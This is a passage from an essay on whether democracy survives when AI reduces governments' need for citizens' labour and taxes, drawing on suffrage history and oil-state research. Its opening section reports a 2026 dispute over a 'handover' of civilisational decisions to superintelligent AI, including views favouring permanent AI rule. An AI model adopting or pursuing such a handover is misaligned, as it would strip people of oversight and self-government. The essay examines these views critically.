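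The writer Ruxandra Teslo found the same resignation when she moved to San Francisco. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an engineer at a leading laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently and preferred this to extinction. Teslo uses "handover" for a future in which people live comfortably but no longer decide their civilisation's direction. Some supporters are enthusiastic about it, including the blogger Scott Alexander, whom she quotes. He would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, once people had satisfied themselves that it shared their values.

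Teslo objects that she cannot see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. According to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026), she also argues that people could not know whether the system would stay benevolent once they had given up oversight, and that a permanent transfer would bind generations who had no part in it. Her objection holds even if the AI governs well, because in Przeworski's terms a ruler that can never lose office is not democratic.

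On 25 November the dispute became public and personal. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that, according to people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, some employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they did them worse. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

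Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Sam Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and that he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month. Neither Wang nor Altman named Anthropic.

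Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He said that AI should be accountable to legitimate democratic processes, and that a society should not give up self-determination to become more efficient or secure. Mills reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) that Amodei opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it is often desirable to let AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kind of products. Axios stood by its report.

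Outside observers disagree about Amodei's denial that he supports AI handover. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public statements. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. All the executives involved are competing for customers and public approval, so their statements are weak evidence of what their companies will do.

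The journalist Garrison Lovely accepts none of these positions as democratic. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), he argues, much as Lazar and Pascal did, that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build a general replacement for human labour. He notes that Anthropic once helped consult about 1,000 Americans on the principles that guide Claude, but that the company decided what to do with their answers. Amodei has suggested that a group of elected governments might one day jointly oversee the technology, though he said this would take years. That would be too late if the forecasts of such AI within a year or two are right.

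Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is reasonable, but the line between them is hard to draw. Sending the nearest ambulance is a task, but deciding which of two patients gets it means judging whose life to put first, and a system that makes that judgement thousands of times a day is setting health policy. Lazar and Pascal worry that people will hand each further kind of decision to AI because the last handover went well.

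On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed a different safeguard in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A smaller gap would make it easier to check what the systems do, but companies and governments would have to agree on the limits and keep to them while competing. Mowshowitz doubts that any laboratory has a workable way to avoid handover other than not building superintelligence.

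A country could let AI do a lot without giving up the right to govern itself. A parliament might put an AI system in charge of the railways for five years, publish its instructions, and then vote on whether to renew it. Parliament could realistically vote no only if the country had another way to run the trains.

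## Did workers' bargaining power win the vote?

According to the dependence argument, rulers and the rich accepted universal suffrage largely because they needed ordinary people. Scholars have tested this claim most thoroughly for industrial workers, who could pressure a government by striking or rebelling. A strike hurts because employers need the work, so it loses its force once AI can do that work, but a rebellion can frighten a government even if none of the rebels has a job.

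### Why the rich might give away the vote

Poor voters can tax the rich, so it is puzzling that a rich elite would let the poor vote. An elite that feared revolution could keep its power by paying the poor not to revolt. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that such payments can fail because the poor do not trust the elite to keep paying once the danger has passed. The vote solves this problem by letting the poor set taxes themselves.

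Suppose one rich household earns 100 a year and ten poor households earn 10 each. A revolution would destroy 35 percent of all income and leave the remaining 130 to the poor households, or 13 a year each. If the poor had the vote, they would tax the rich household down to 40 a year and share the revenue, which would leave each of them with 16. Both sides would prefer this to a revolution, in which the rich household would lose everything.

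The rich household would do better still by paying only when it has to. The poor can rebel only in dangerous years, for instance during a slump or after a lost war. In those years the rich household could raise each poor household's income to 16, and in quiet years it could pay nothing. Let *q* be the chance that any future year is dangerous, and suppose people value each year's income at 0.9 times the income of the year before. In a dangerous year, a poor household would value this offer at

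16 + 9 × (16*q* + 10(1 − *q*)) = 106 + 54*q*

where 9 is the value today of receiving 1 in every later year. By the same reckoning, a revolution is worth 130 and the vote is worth 160. If one year in ten is dangerous, the payments are worth only about 111, so the poor will rebel unless they get the vote. If six years in ten are dangerous, the payments are worth about 138. The poor then accept them, and the rich keep power.

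A labour movement that constantly threatens the government may therefore be less likely to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, had a welfare state long before it had a government answerable to voters. In Britain and France, workers were less organised, and the elite extended the vote.

The model does not depend on the rich needing the poor's work. The poor have power because they can overthrow the government and seize property, and they would have that power even if they were unemployed. The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote back. If the elite could cancel elections once the threat of revolution had passed, the vote would be worth no more to the poor than the payments. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this assumption by arguing that people are harder to exclude once they have formed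 parties, and they allow for coups in later work.

### Britain in 1832 and 1867

Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first of Britain's great electoral reforms, told parliament in 1831 that he opposed universal suffrage and wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Over the previous two decades, textile workers had smashed machines and cavalry had charged a crowd demanding reform at Peterloo in Manchester. In the Swing riots of 1830, farm labourers across southern England had often destroyed the threshing machines that took away their winter work. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, cite research linking the Swing riots to support for the reform. If the link is real, labourers helped to change the constitution while machines were reducing the need for their work.

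Hardly any of the rioters gained the vote, however. The 1832 act raised the electorate to 813,000 but left some 23 million people without the vote. In Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, a partial reform like this is useless because the poor still cannot outvote the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson say that adding a middle class would allow for gradual reform. Aidt and Jensen suggest that a government can prevent a revolution by giving the vote to the middle-class radicals who would have led it. Their explanation fits 1832 better, but it means the rioters' power won votes mainly for other people.

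The Chartists, the largest workers' movement of the next two decades, demanded the vote for all men. Parliament rejected their petitions, even after strikes spread through the industrial districts in 1842. During the 1850s Lord John Russell proposed giving the vote to better-off workers, but the House of Commons saw no need for it.

By 1866 a sharp recession had caused widespread hardship, and campaigners for reform had founded two national organisations. That July, riots broke out in Hyde Park. The next year parliament increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, which made working-class voters the majority in every urban constituency.

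Rivalry between the parties also played a part. Benjamin Disraeli, a Conservative leader, helped defeat a Liberal reform bill in 1866 and then passed a more radical one himself, perhaps hoping that the new voters would be grateful. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that this was his motive, because the 1867 act increased the electorate by 145 percent in the towns but only 45 percent in the Conservatives' rural strongholds, and the Conservatives lost the next election. They argue that both parties thought reform was inevitable and competed to shape it. But Disraeli may have misjudged the new voters, as politicians often do. Party rivalry may have decided how many workers got the vote, even if unrest made some reform unavoidable.

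The theory also predicts that the new voters will use their power to redistribute income. In Britain, taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to about 19 percent in 1927, though the First World War must explain part of that. The share of ten-year-olds enrolled in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* covers a wider range of countries and finds that democracy does not reliably reduce inequality. Acemoglu and Robinson, who created the theory, wrote the paper with Naidu and others. The finding qualifies the theory but doesn't refute its account of why elites gave way, which depends on what people expected at the time. Lord Elcho, who opposed reform in the 1860s, expected democracy to let the poor tax the rich.

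### Revolutions abroad and reform at home

A government's fear of revolution is hard to measure. Counting riots at home can mislead, because a government that reforms early may never face any. Aidt and Jensen therefore looked at revolutions in other countries, which could alarm a government and encourage its opponents without being caused by its own policies. As revolution spread across central Europe in March 1848, for example, the Danish king promised reform before it reached Copenhagen.

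The study covers 12 Western European countries from 1820 to 1938. Each additional revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with an increase of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. Because suffrage in one year depends heavily on suffrage the year before, the estimated long-run effect is around 30 points. A revolution abroad also raised the odds that a country would pass a major suffrage reform that year by 75 percent. Nearby revolutions had larger effects than distant ones, as one would expect if news of them changed people's estimate of the danger at home.

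The main difficulty is that most of Europe heard about the same revolutions at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate from those of anything else that happened across the continent in those years. When Aidt and Jensen control for each year separately, their estimate becomes less precise but stays positive. They also acknowledge that a foreign revolution might work by giving reformers within the elite a better argument, without frightening the rest of the elite directly.

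These results concern armed struggles for control of the state. The comparable evidence for strikes is weaker. Aidt and Jensen report that an earlier study by Kim found a connection between strikes and suffrage reform in 12 Western European countries, but that the connection does not hold up after allowing for lasting differences between countries or for changes that affected all of them.

Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* includes an objection from the economist Roger Congleton. He points out that governments almost always passed reforms through existing constitutional procedures, and that many large demonstrations achieved nothing obvious. A government can follow legal procedure and still act out of fear, as Grey's speech shows. The failed demonstrations are a harder problem, because a theory that explains success by a credible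 threat needs a way to identify credible threats before the outcome is known.

### Movements that workers led

In *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992), Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens compared the histories of countries in Europe and the Americas. They concluded that industrial growth helped democracy mainly by strengthening organised workers and weakening large landowners. Workers pushed for full suffrage more consistently than any other class, while the middle class often lost interest once it could vote. But workers were rarely strong enough to win without allies.

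Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *Who Revolts?*, tested whether this pattern holds worldwide. They recorded which social groups dominated each major movement against a government in about 150 countries between 1900 and 2006. Democracy was more likely to follow movements led by industrial workers than to follow other movements or no mass movement, and this result survived many checks. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. Peasant movements rarely led to democracy, according to the researchers' summary for general readers, *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*.

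These are comparisons, not experiments, and workers may be more willing to join a movement that already looks likely to win. Besides being able to stop production, industrial workers live close together in cities and can organise through unions, international labour networks and political parties. Isolating the effect of their economic importance would require comparing movements that were equally well organised but differed in how much the country depended on their members' work.

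*Striking it Free?* (2017) comes closer to doing this. It argues that protest campaigns gain leverage from organisations whose members the state partly depends on, and finds that campaigns did better when national trade unions took part. Unions also have local branches that can keep a campaign going after its first defeats, so the finding may reflect their organisation as well as the state's dependence on their members.

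The breadth of a movement matters too. *Joining forces* (Dahlum, 2023) found that campaigns drawing on several social groups were more likely to overthrow dictatorships and establish democratic institutions, and that their size did not fully explain this. In El Salvador, a campaign made up mostly of peasants failed to bring down the country's ruler in 1932, but workers, public employees, peasants and the urban middle class together succeeded in 1944. A broad coalition can disrupt more of the economy, but its members are also more likely to have relatives and friends in the government and the army.

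### Other reasons to share power

Several rival theories give workers a smaller part. The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that rising economic groups, such as manufacturers and merchants, demanded representation to protect their property from the state. In their account, the newly rich fear the ruler more than they fear the poor. Ansell and Samuels therefore expect democracy where new industries have made some people rich and incomes unequal, but not where a few families own most of the land. Britain's 1832 reform fits this theory well, since Manchester had no member of parliament of its own until then. The theory explains less well why parliament later gave the vote to workers, who might themselves threaten the manufacturers' property.

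The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico suggest that part of the elite may have wanted to extend the vote for its own benefit. When only a few people can vote, politicians win elections by handing out jobs and favours. As the electorate grows, favours become too expensive, and candidates do better by promising public goods such as clean water. Rich people who received few favours but lived in cities with cholera could gain from a wider vote. Aidt and Jensen used the growth of cities as a rough measure of demand for public goods and mostly found no connection with suffrage. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because they did not design their study to test it.

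On either theory, elites had reasons to share power even if they neither feared nor needed the poor. If Ansell and Samuels are right, the number of independent business owners who want protection against the state may matter more for democracy under AI than the number of people with jobs.

Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, puts more weight on the kind of work industry needed. Early factories relied on unskilled workers, and the share of British national income going to labour fell from about 60 percent in 1800 to 45 percent by 1845. Factory owners needed workers as a group, but they could easily replace any one of them. With inequality so high, the rich would not risk full democracy. Electricity and the assembly line then increased demand for people who could read instructions and maintain machines. The average yearly wage in the American car industry rose from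 $594 in 1904 to more than $1,600 in 1924. Boix argues that this made democracy less dangerous to the rich, because workers who earned more had less reason to vote for radical redistribution.

Boix thinks falling inequality made universal suffrage possible, while Acemoglu and Robinson think rising inequality made revolution more likely and forced the elite to extend the vote. Aidt and Jensen found that foreign revolutions led to larger extensions of the vote where incomes were less unequal. This suggests a way to combine the two views, since a government may need both to fear revolution and to find a wider vote tolerable before it extends the vote.

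A related explanation is that industrialists supported democracy because they wanted educated workers. Von Knebel notes that investment in education could take decades to pay off and that the benefits were spread across the whole economy, so a single factory owner would have gained little from it.

Ideas also changed who could vote. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute women's suffrage in Britain, which parliament granted in two stages in 1918 and 1928, mostly to changing attitudes towards women. The suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but they never came close to starting a revolution. This is a large exception, because women are half of the adult population. Acemoglu and Robinson think ideas mattered less for poor men, since Rousseau and Paine had many readers across Europe long before elites in Germany and Sweden gave way. Aidt and Jensen counted how many of some 370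 prominent liberal writers lived in each country and found no clear effect on the suffrage, though the number of writers is a poor measure of how many people they persuaded.

Kurzman and Leahey (2004), in *Intellectuals and Democratization, 1905–1912 and 1989–1996*, find that countries with a larger proportion of highly educated adults made more democratic progress in the 1990s. They link this to the role of intellectuals in the democratic movements before the First World War. Educated people can spread ideas, but they also staff ministries, newspapers and courts, so the finding could reflect their ideas, their bargaining power, or both.

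Religion and foreign governments have also mattered. The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the Catholic Church some of the credit for the transitions to democracy of the 1970s and 1980s, because it had turned against dictatorships it once tolerated. After 1945 the Allies oversaw new democratic constitutions in West Germany and Japan. *Labor and Democratization* (Collier and Mahoney, 1995) links many of the democracies that began between 1943 and 1962 to outside influences, including the end of colonial rule.

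### Broad suffrage without an industrial working class

India is the largest of these cases. Its 1950 constitution gave every adult the vote, and more than 170 million people could vote in the first general election. About seven in ten workers were in agriculture, and fewer than one person in five could read. Only a minority of adults had been able to elect the provincial politicians who chose the assembly that wrote the constitution. The Congress party had supported universal suffrage for about two decades as part of its case against British rule, and no general strike forced the assembly to extend the vote to the remaining adults.

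India shows that universal suffrage does not require a strong industrial workforce. It is weaker evidence against the dependence argument as a whole, because Indians put pressure on Britain by withholding things it needed. They boycotted British goods, resigned from official posts and refused to pay taxes. That pressure helps explain why the British left, but not why Indian leaders then gave the vote to millions of landless labourers who had little power over them.

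Suffrage also came before heavy industry in parts of the West. According to Boix, a few American states and several Swiss cantons had universal male suffrage before 1848. The workers who helped win it in France that year were mainly artisans. They fought in the streets of Paris, and their power owed little to factory output.

### How much did strikes win?

Strikes, riots and other causes often came together, but their importance varied from case to case.

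| Reform | Strikes | Riots or revolt | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1832 | Minor | Major | Demands from new industrial towns |
| France, 1848 | Minor | Decisive | Collapse of the monarchy |
| Britain, 1867 | Minor | Important | Demonstrations and party rivalry |
| Belgium, 1893 | Decisive | Some clashes | Socialist campaign for the vote |
| Sweden, 1909 and 1918 | Important | Fear of revolution | Liberal and socialist parties |
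| Germany, 1918–19 | Important | Decisive | Defeat in war |
| British women, 1918 and 1928 | None | Limited violence | Changing attitudes |
| India, 1950 | Minor | Minor | Independence and Congress's commitment |

Belgium is the clearest case of a strike winning the vote. In April 1893 its parliament voted down universal male suffrage, the socialists called a general strike, and within about a week parliament accepted it, though with extra votes for richer and better-educated men. In Sweden the effect of strikes is harder to separate from fear of revolution, because the labour protests of November 1918 came a year after the Russian Revolution and in the same month as the German one.

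The evidence that riots and revolts helped extend the vote in nineteenth-century Europe is therefore stronger than the evidence that strikes did. Strikes and unions mattered more in the twentieth century, when organised labour was critical to transitions to democracy in Brazil, Poland, South Africa, South Korea, Spain and Uruguay. Neither explains women's suffrage in Britain or universal suffrage in India, which together enfranchised far more people than the 1832 and 1867 Reform Acts. The causes overlap too much to estimate reliably what percentage of the expansion came from workers' bargaining power, but the ability to stop work was one of several routes to the vote.

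### Keeping the vote once people have it

The pressure that creates a democracy may not last long enough to protect it. According to Boix, 28 countries, or 42 percent of all independent states, had competitive elections and universal male suffrage after the First World War. By 1940, only 13 did.

Germany had a powerful labour movement at both the beginning and the end of its first democracy. In March 1920 a general strike helped defeat a right-wing coup within days. In early 1933, when about six million Germans were out of work, union leaders called no general strike against Hitler. Unemployment was one reason, because a strike is much harder to sustain when employers can replace the strikers with people desperate for work. It also mattered that Hitler had taken office legally and that the socialist and communist parties were bitter enemies.

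Recent evidence gives little reason to rely on unions to protect democracy. In *Labor Unions Are Not the “Bulwark of Democracy”*, Ahlquist and Ntounias (2026) distinguish keeping anti-democratic parties out of power from resisting them once they have it. Across 34 European countries, they found almost no relationship between union strength and the vote for anti-establishment parties. In the 2024 US presidential election, 55 percent of union members without a college degree who voted for a major party chose Donald Trump, compared with 54 percent of similar non-members.

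Ahlquist and Ntounias then examined 11 cases since 2000 in which elected governments had weakened democracy. In none of them did a majority of the country experts surveyed identify workers and their unions as an important source of opposition. In Poland and Mexico, most experts counted them among the government's supporters. The researchers suggest this is partly because unions have lost members and come to depend more on legal privileges, such as the automatic collection of dues, which a hostile government can take away. The expert ratings are imprecise, and the survey category covers urban workers in general as well as unions. South Korea is one exception. When its president declared martial law in December 2024, a union federation helped to organise a general strike within hours, and the president's attempt failed.

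Union membership in the American private sector has fallen from about 35 percent in the mid-twentieth century to under 6 percent, and most other rich democracies have also seen steep declines. Most of these countries are still democracies, which suggests that something other than organised labour helps to sustain them, perhaps including their wealth. But the decline of unions does not show how democracy would fare under automation, because non-union American workers could still halt the economy by staying at home, although they would find it hard to coordinate.

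## Do governments that do not need their citizens' taxes stop answering to them?

People refused to pay taxes long before factory workers went on strike, and many historians and political scientists trace the power of parliaments to such refusals. If they are right, a government that can fund itself without taxing its people has less reason to listen to them. Scholars have mostly tested this idea on countries that depend on oil revenue.

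### Why rulers traded power for revenue

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that early modern European rulers needed more and more money for war, that their subjects resisted paying, and that rulers made concessions to get the money. Weigel gives England as an example in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*. Taxpayers there refused the king's demands and deepened his financial crises, until the revolution of 1688 gave Parliament more power over the Crown.

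The political scientist Robert Bates and the economist Da-Hsiang Donald Lien added that the concessions go to people who can keep their wealth out of the ruler's reach. A ruler can tax a field whatever its owner thinks, but merchants can hide their money or take it abroad. Wiens, Poast and Clark explain in *The Political Resource Curse* that a ruler who depends on people with mobile assets has to promise them policies they like. They will believe the promise only if they have some way to hold the ruler to it, such as a parliament.

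Suppose the merchants of a small kingdom earn 100 a year. If the king taxes them at 50 percent, they hide four-fifths of their income and he collects 10. If he lets an assembly of merchants approve his spending, they pay 20 percent openly and he collects 20, so sharing power doubles his revenue. Then a mine on royal land starts to bring in 200 a year. An assembly would now raise his revenue only from 210 to 220, and he may decide that an extra 5 percent isn't worth letting merchants question his wars.

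Rulers' need for taxes explains parliaments better than it explains universal suffrage. A king who needs merchants' money has a reason to consult them, but not their servants. When Britain gave many urban workers the vote in 1867, few of them earned enough to pay income tax, though they did pay duties on beer and tea. Taxes also don't always lead to bargaining. The political scientist John Waterbury found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but he found little evidence that it had led to demands for democracy.

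### States that live on rents

A rentier state gets most of its income from sources such as oil and needs little tax from its citizens. The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran that defined such states by the large payments they receive from foreigners. Hazem Beblawi later added that the money goes directly to the state and that only a few people help to produce it. Smith and Waldner write in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that Beblawi, Giacomo Luciani and others reversed the old slogan about taxation to "no representation without taxation".

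*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) lists ways besides low taxes in which oil might protect a dictatorship. The government can buy support with jobs and subsidies, crowd out independent associations, and pay for larger security forces. An economy built on oil may also move few people into the industrial and service jobs that seem to encourage demands for democracy.

Some histories fit the theory well. After the discovery of oil, the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to merchants. In Jordan, pressure for representation grew in the 1980s after foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad declined. But a ruler who doesn't need his subjects' money can still lose power to them. The Shah of Iran had plenty of oil revenue in 1979, and the sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that he fell partly because the oil had let him rule without allying with any independent social class.

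### Does oil hold back democracy?

Ross tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He compared each country's democracy score, from 0 to 10, with its fuel exports as a share of its economy five years earlier. He allowed for income, religion, membership of the OECD and the country's previous score. Relying on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lowered a state's score by about 1.5 points.

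The estimated harm was much greater in poor countries. Ross imagines a country of 20 million people that discovers an oil field worth $10 billion a year. His model predicts that the country will lose 0.93 points over five years if income per person is $800, but only 0.16 points if it is $8,000.

Ross also found that governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits, goods and services were more democratic. Controlling for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil on democracy by 17 percent, so taxes may explain part of oil's effect, but probably not most of it. He found no link between taxes and democracy two or three years after a change in taxes, which suggests that people respond to a tax rise quickly or not at all.

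Such comparisons can mislead because oil states differ from other states in many ways besides oil, including colonial history, the power of ruling families and relations with neighbours. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself at other times. When Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he reports in a footnote.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) centred *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* on this kind of comparison and extended the data back to 1800. Of the 53 countries they examined that relied on oil or minerals, more resource wealth went with less democracy in eight and more democracy in 19, while the other 26 had no clear pattern. A statistical model covering 163 countries also showed no sign that resource wealth harmed democracy.

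Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reply that most of those two centuries provide little evidence, because no country produced much oil before 1918 and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept most of the profit until governments nationalised their oil industries or forced better contracts on the companies, mainly in the 1970s. One estimate puts governments' share of oil profits at 50 percent in the early 1960s and 98 percent by 1974. If oil protects dictators by giving them money, it would have had little effect before governments received most of the profit.

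Andersen and Ross used Haber and Menaldo's data to calculate how often countries became democratic in a given year. They counted a country as an oil producer if its oil was worth more than $100 per person.

| Years | Without oil | With oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the rates in the last row, a dictatorship without oil would have about a 56 percent chance of becoming democratic within 22 years, and one with oil about a 29 percent chance. The rate for oil producers had barely changed since the earlier period, while the rate for other dictatorships had become much higher, so studying only the oil producers would miss the difference.

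The same break appears when Andersen and Ross compare countries with themselves over time, but the size of the effect depends on the year they choose for the break. A large rise in oil income lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the break is set at 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is set at 1984. They believe nationalisation caused the change but say they cannot prove it without better data on when each country took control of its oil.

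Other researchers doubt that oil generally harms democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy. Smith and Waldner argue that the harm is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Some of these are tiny and might not have survived as separate countries without oil, so a data set of surviving countries includes them but omits similar monarchies that larger neighbours absorbed. After correcting for this, Smith and Waldner no longer find the effect. Latin American oil producers, including Mexico, became democratic, as did oil-rich Indonesia. Mexico and Indonesia had both been long-standing dictatorships.

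In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) narrowed his original claim to say that petroleum makes authoritarian governments more durable. The evidence supports this for the Gulf since the 1970s and is mixed elsewhere. The evidence that oil destroys democracies is much weaker. Wiens and colleagues tested the two claims separately, using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. They found that dependence on oil and other resources made dictatorships less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Their data include only 72 cases in which a democracy became a dictatorship, so they could have missed a modest effect.

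### What happens when a government starts to tax

Researchers cannot easily isolate the effect of taxes by comparing countries, but they can compare places within a country when the government taxes some before others. In 2016 the provincial government in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, began its first citywide effort to collect property tax from ordinary residents. It chose at random which of 356 neighbourhoods its collectors would visit. The collectors went door to door in those neighbourhoods, registered the owners and asked them to pay on the spot. Owners in the other neighbourhoods were still supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves, but almost none did.

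Weigel measured whether residents then attended town hall meetings with officials or submitted written evaluations of the government. Taking part cost the average person about a day's household income in travel and lost time. About 21 percent of people took part in neighbourhoods with tax collectors, compared with 16 percent in those without. This increase of nearly a third showed no sign of fading over the following months.

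Only 11.6 percent of owners in the visited neighbourhoods paid the tax, and 86 percent of participants there had not paid. Among people the collectors had registered, payers were no more likely to take part than non-payers. This fits the idea that citizens bargain with the government over tax, because people who have not yet paid can still withhold the money. One resident asked why the people of Lukonga should pay "when the roads are in such disastrous condition". But some people who had already paid also took part, and Weigel thinks the visits may also have convinced people that the government was capable enough to be worth addressing.

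The experiment did not measure whether the government gave residents anything in return. Weigel points out that a government that expects taxes to provoke demands might prefer less visible taxes, such as import duties, which people pay through higher prices. ICTD, a research centre that studies taxation in poorer countries, adds that three-quarters of the people at the meetings were men. So taxing everyone may give some groups much more of a voice than others.

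In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) used an awareness campaign involving 1,863 people in Indonesia to compare taxes with windfalls, meaning money that a government receives without taxing its citizens, such as oil revenue or foreign aid. She also tested how people responded to information about the government. Her main result was that people were more motivated to monitor and punish the government when they paid taxes, according to the Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?* Other researchers reran her analysis on her data and reproduced seven of its eight claims, according to the paper's entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. Their work checks her calculations, but not whether people elsewhere would react the same way.

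Paying taxes may lead people to hold a government to account because they feel the money is their own. Alvarado et al. (2024) tested this feeling in Peruvian districts that receive fees from mining companies. They told people about a local budget of a fixed size, varied whether it came from taxes or mining fees, and tried to strengthen people's sense that it belonged to them. This was easier when the money came from taxes, but many people were barely aware of the taxes they paid, which weakened the effect. A government funded by AI profits might find it as hard as one funded by mining fees to persuade citizens that the money was theirs, and it would have little reason to try.

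### Norway had a parliament before it had oil

Norway is the usual counterexample to the rentier theory. In 1995 its fuel exports were worth 13 percent of its economy, more than Iran's had been in 1983, yet it remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. Wiens and colleagues attribute this to Norway having become democratic before it became rich in oil. It adopted a constitution in 1814 and gave women the vote in 1913, long before it discovered its first large oil field in 1969. Voters, courts and an opposition were therefore already able to monitor how ministers spent the oil money.

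Norway now taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent and puts its oil revenue into a fund invested abroad. Under a guideline that parliament adopted in 2001, governments should on average spend only the fund's expected return, currently estimated at 3 percent a year. That still pays for a fifth or more of the budget, so Norway is a working example of a democracy that draws a large income from a source other than its people's taxes.

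Venezuela's oil industry was already large when democracy took hold there in 1958. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argued that oil money helped keep that democracy stable for decades. From 1999, elected governments used oil revenue to build support while weakening the courts and the opposition, and the country became a dictatorship. The contrast with Norway suggests that institutions built without oil are sturdier, though Norway was also richer and more equal.

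Norway's government still needs its people. Most of the budget comes from other taxes, and Norwegians staff the hospitals, schools, ports and oil platforms. If a government raided the fund and cancelled the next election, they could stop work and withhold their taxes. Norway therefore shows what happens when citizens supply a smaller part of the revenue, but it doesn't settle the harder question that AI raises, which is whether a government would still answer to citizens who supplied little revenue or labour.

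### Where the money comes from now

Rich democracies are still a long way from funding themselves with revenue from AI. Individual income tax provided about 51 percent of US federal revenue in the 2025 fiscal year, payroll taxes another 33 percent, and corporate income tax about 9 percent, according to US Treasury figures. In Britain, income tax and national insurance make up about 55 percent of what the tax authority collects. In Germany, personal income tax and social security contributions made up about two-thirds of all tax revenue in the early 2020s, according to OECD figures.

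These figures somewhat overstate the importance of work, because income tax also falls on investments, pensions and the profits of small businesses. But they also understate it by leaving out sales taxes, which most people pay out of their wages.

A government could become less dependent on workers' taxes without anyone voting for that or changing a tax rate. In the earlier example, the economy grows from 100 to 1,500 while wages rise only from 60 to 75. If the government taxes wages at 30 percent and income from capital at 10 percent, it first collects 18 from wages and 4 from capital. If workers all stopped paying tax, it would lose 82 percent of its revenue. Later it collects 22.5 from wages and 142.5 from capital, more than seven times as much in total, and would lose only 14 percent if workers stopped paying.

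### How far AI resembles oil

An AI economy, like an oil state, would earn a great deal from the work of few people. Drago and Laine base their "intelligence curse" on this similarity. But the ownership of AI today resembles that of oil before the 1970s, in that private companies receive the income and governments get only what they can tax. Andersen and Ross found no sign that oil held back democracy under that arrangement. By their reasoning, the danger would grow if a state took over the AI companies or came to depend on taxing them. Yet a state would need to do one or the other to support citizens who had lost their wages, so it might become a rentier state by helping them.

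Ross's tax results cannot show whether taxing AI companies would be safer than owning them, because his measure combines taxes on profits with taxes on wages. By that measure, a government funded by taxing the profits of five AI companies would look the same as one funded by taxing every household.

AI is also easier to move than oil. A government can seize an oil field because the field stays where it is. A data centre is hard to move once it is running, but its owner can build the next one in another country, copy a model abroad within hours and report profits wherever taxes are low. In the example above, if owners moved a sixth of their computing abroad, the government would lose more revenue than if every worker stopped paying tax. Bates and Lien's theory then predicts that the government will still bargain, but will make its concessions to the owners. A government that depends on mobile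 AI companies therefore has to please a few people, unlike an oil-rich king, but it can ignore everyone else.

Most countries have no leading AI company. If their firms replaced staff with AI systems rented from abroad, their governments would lose taxes on wages, and much of the profit would go abroad. These governments would be poor rather than independent of their citizens, and might still need whatever taxes those citizens could pay. They would also depend on foreign suppliers, whom their voters cannot remove.

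Gulf monarchies such as Qatar come closest today to needing neither their citizens' taxes nor most of their labour. Gas and oil pay for the state, and foreigners, who cannot vote, make up the great majority of the workforce. Citizens have free health care and well-paid government jobs, but almost no say in who rules them. However, Qatar's ruling family was already in power before the oil came, so oil wealth did not replace an elected government there.

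## What happens when soldiers, police and officials can be replaced?

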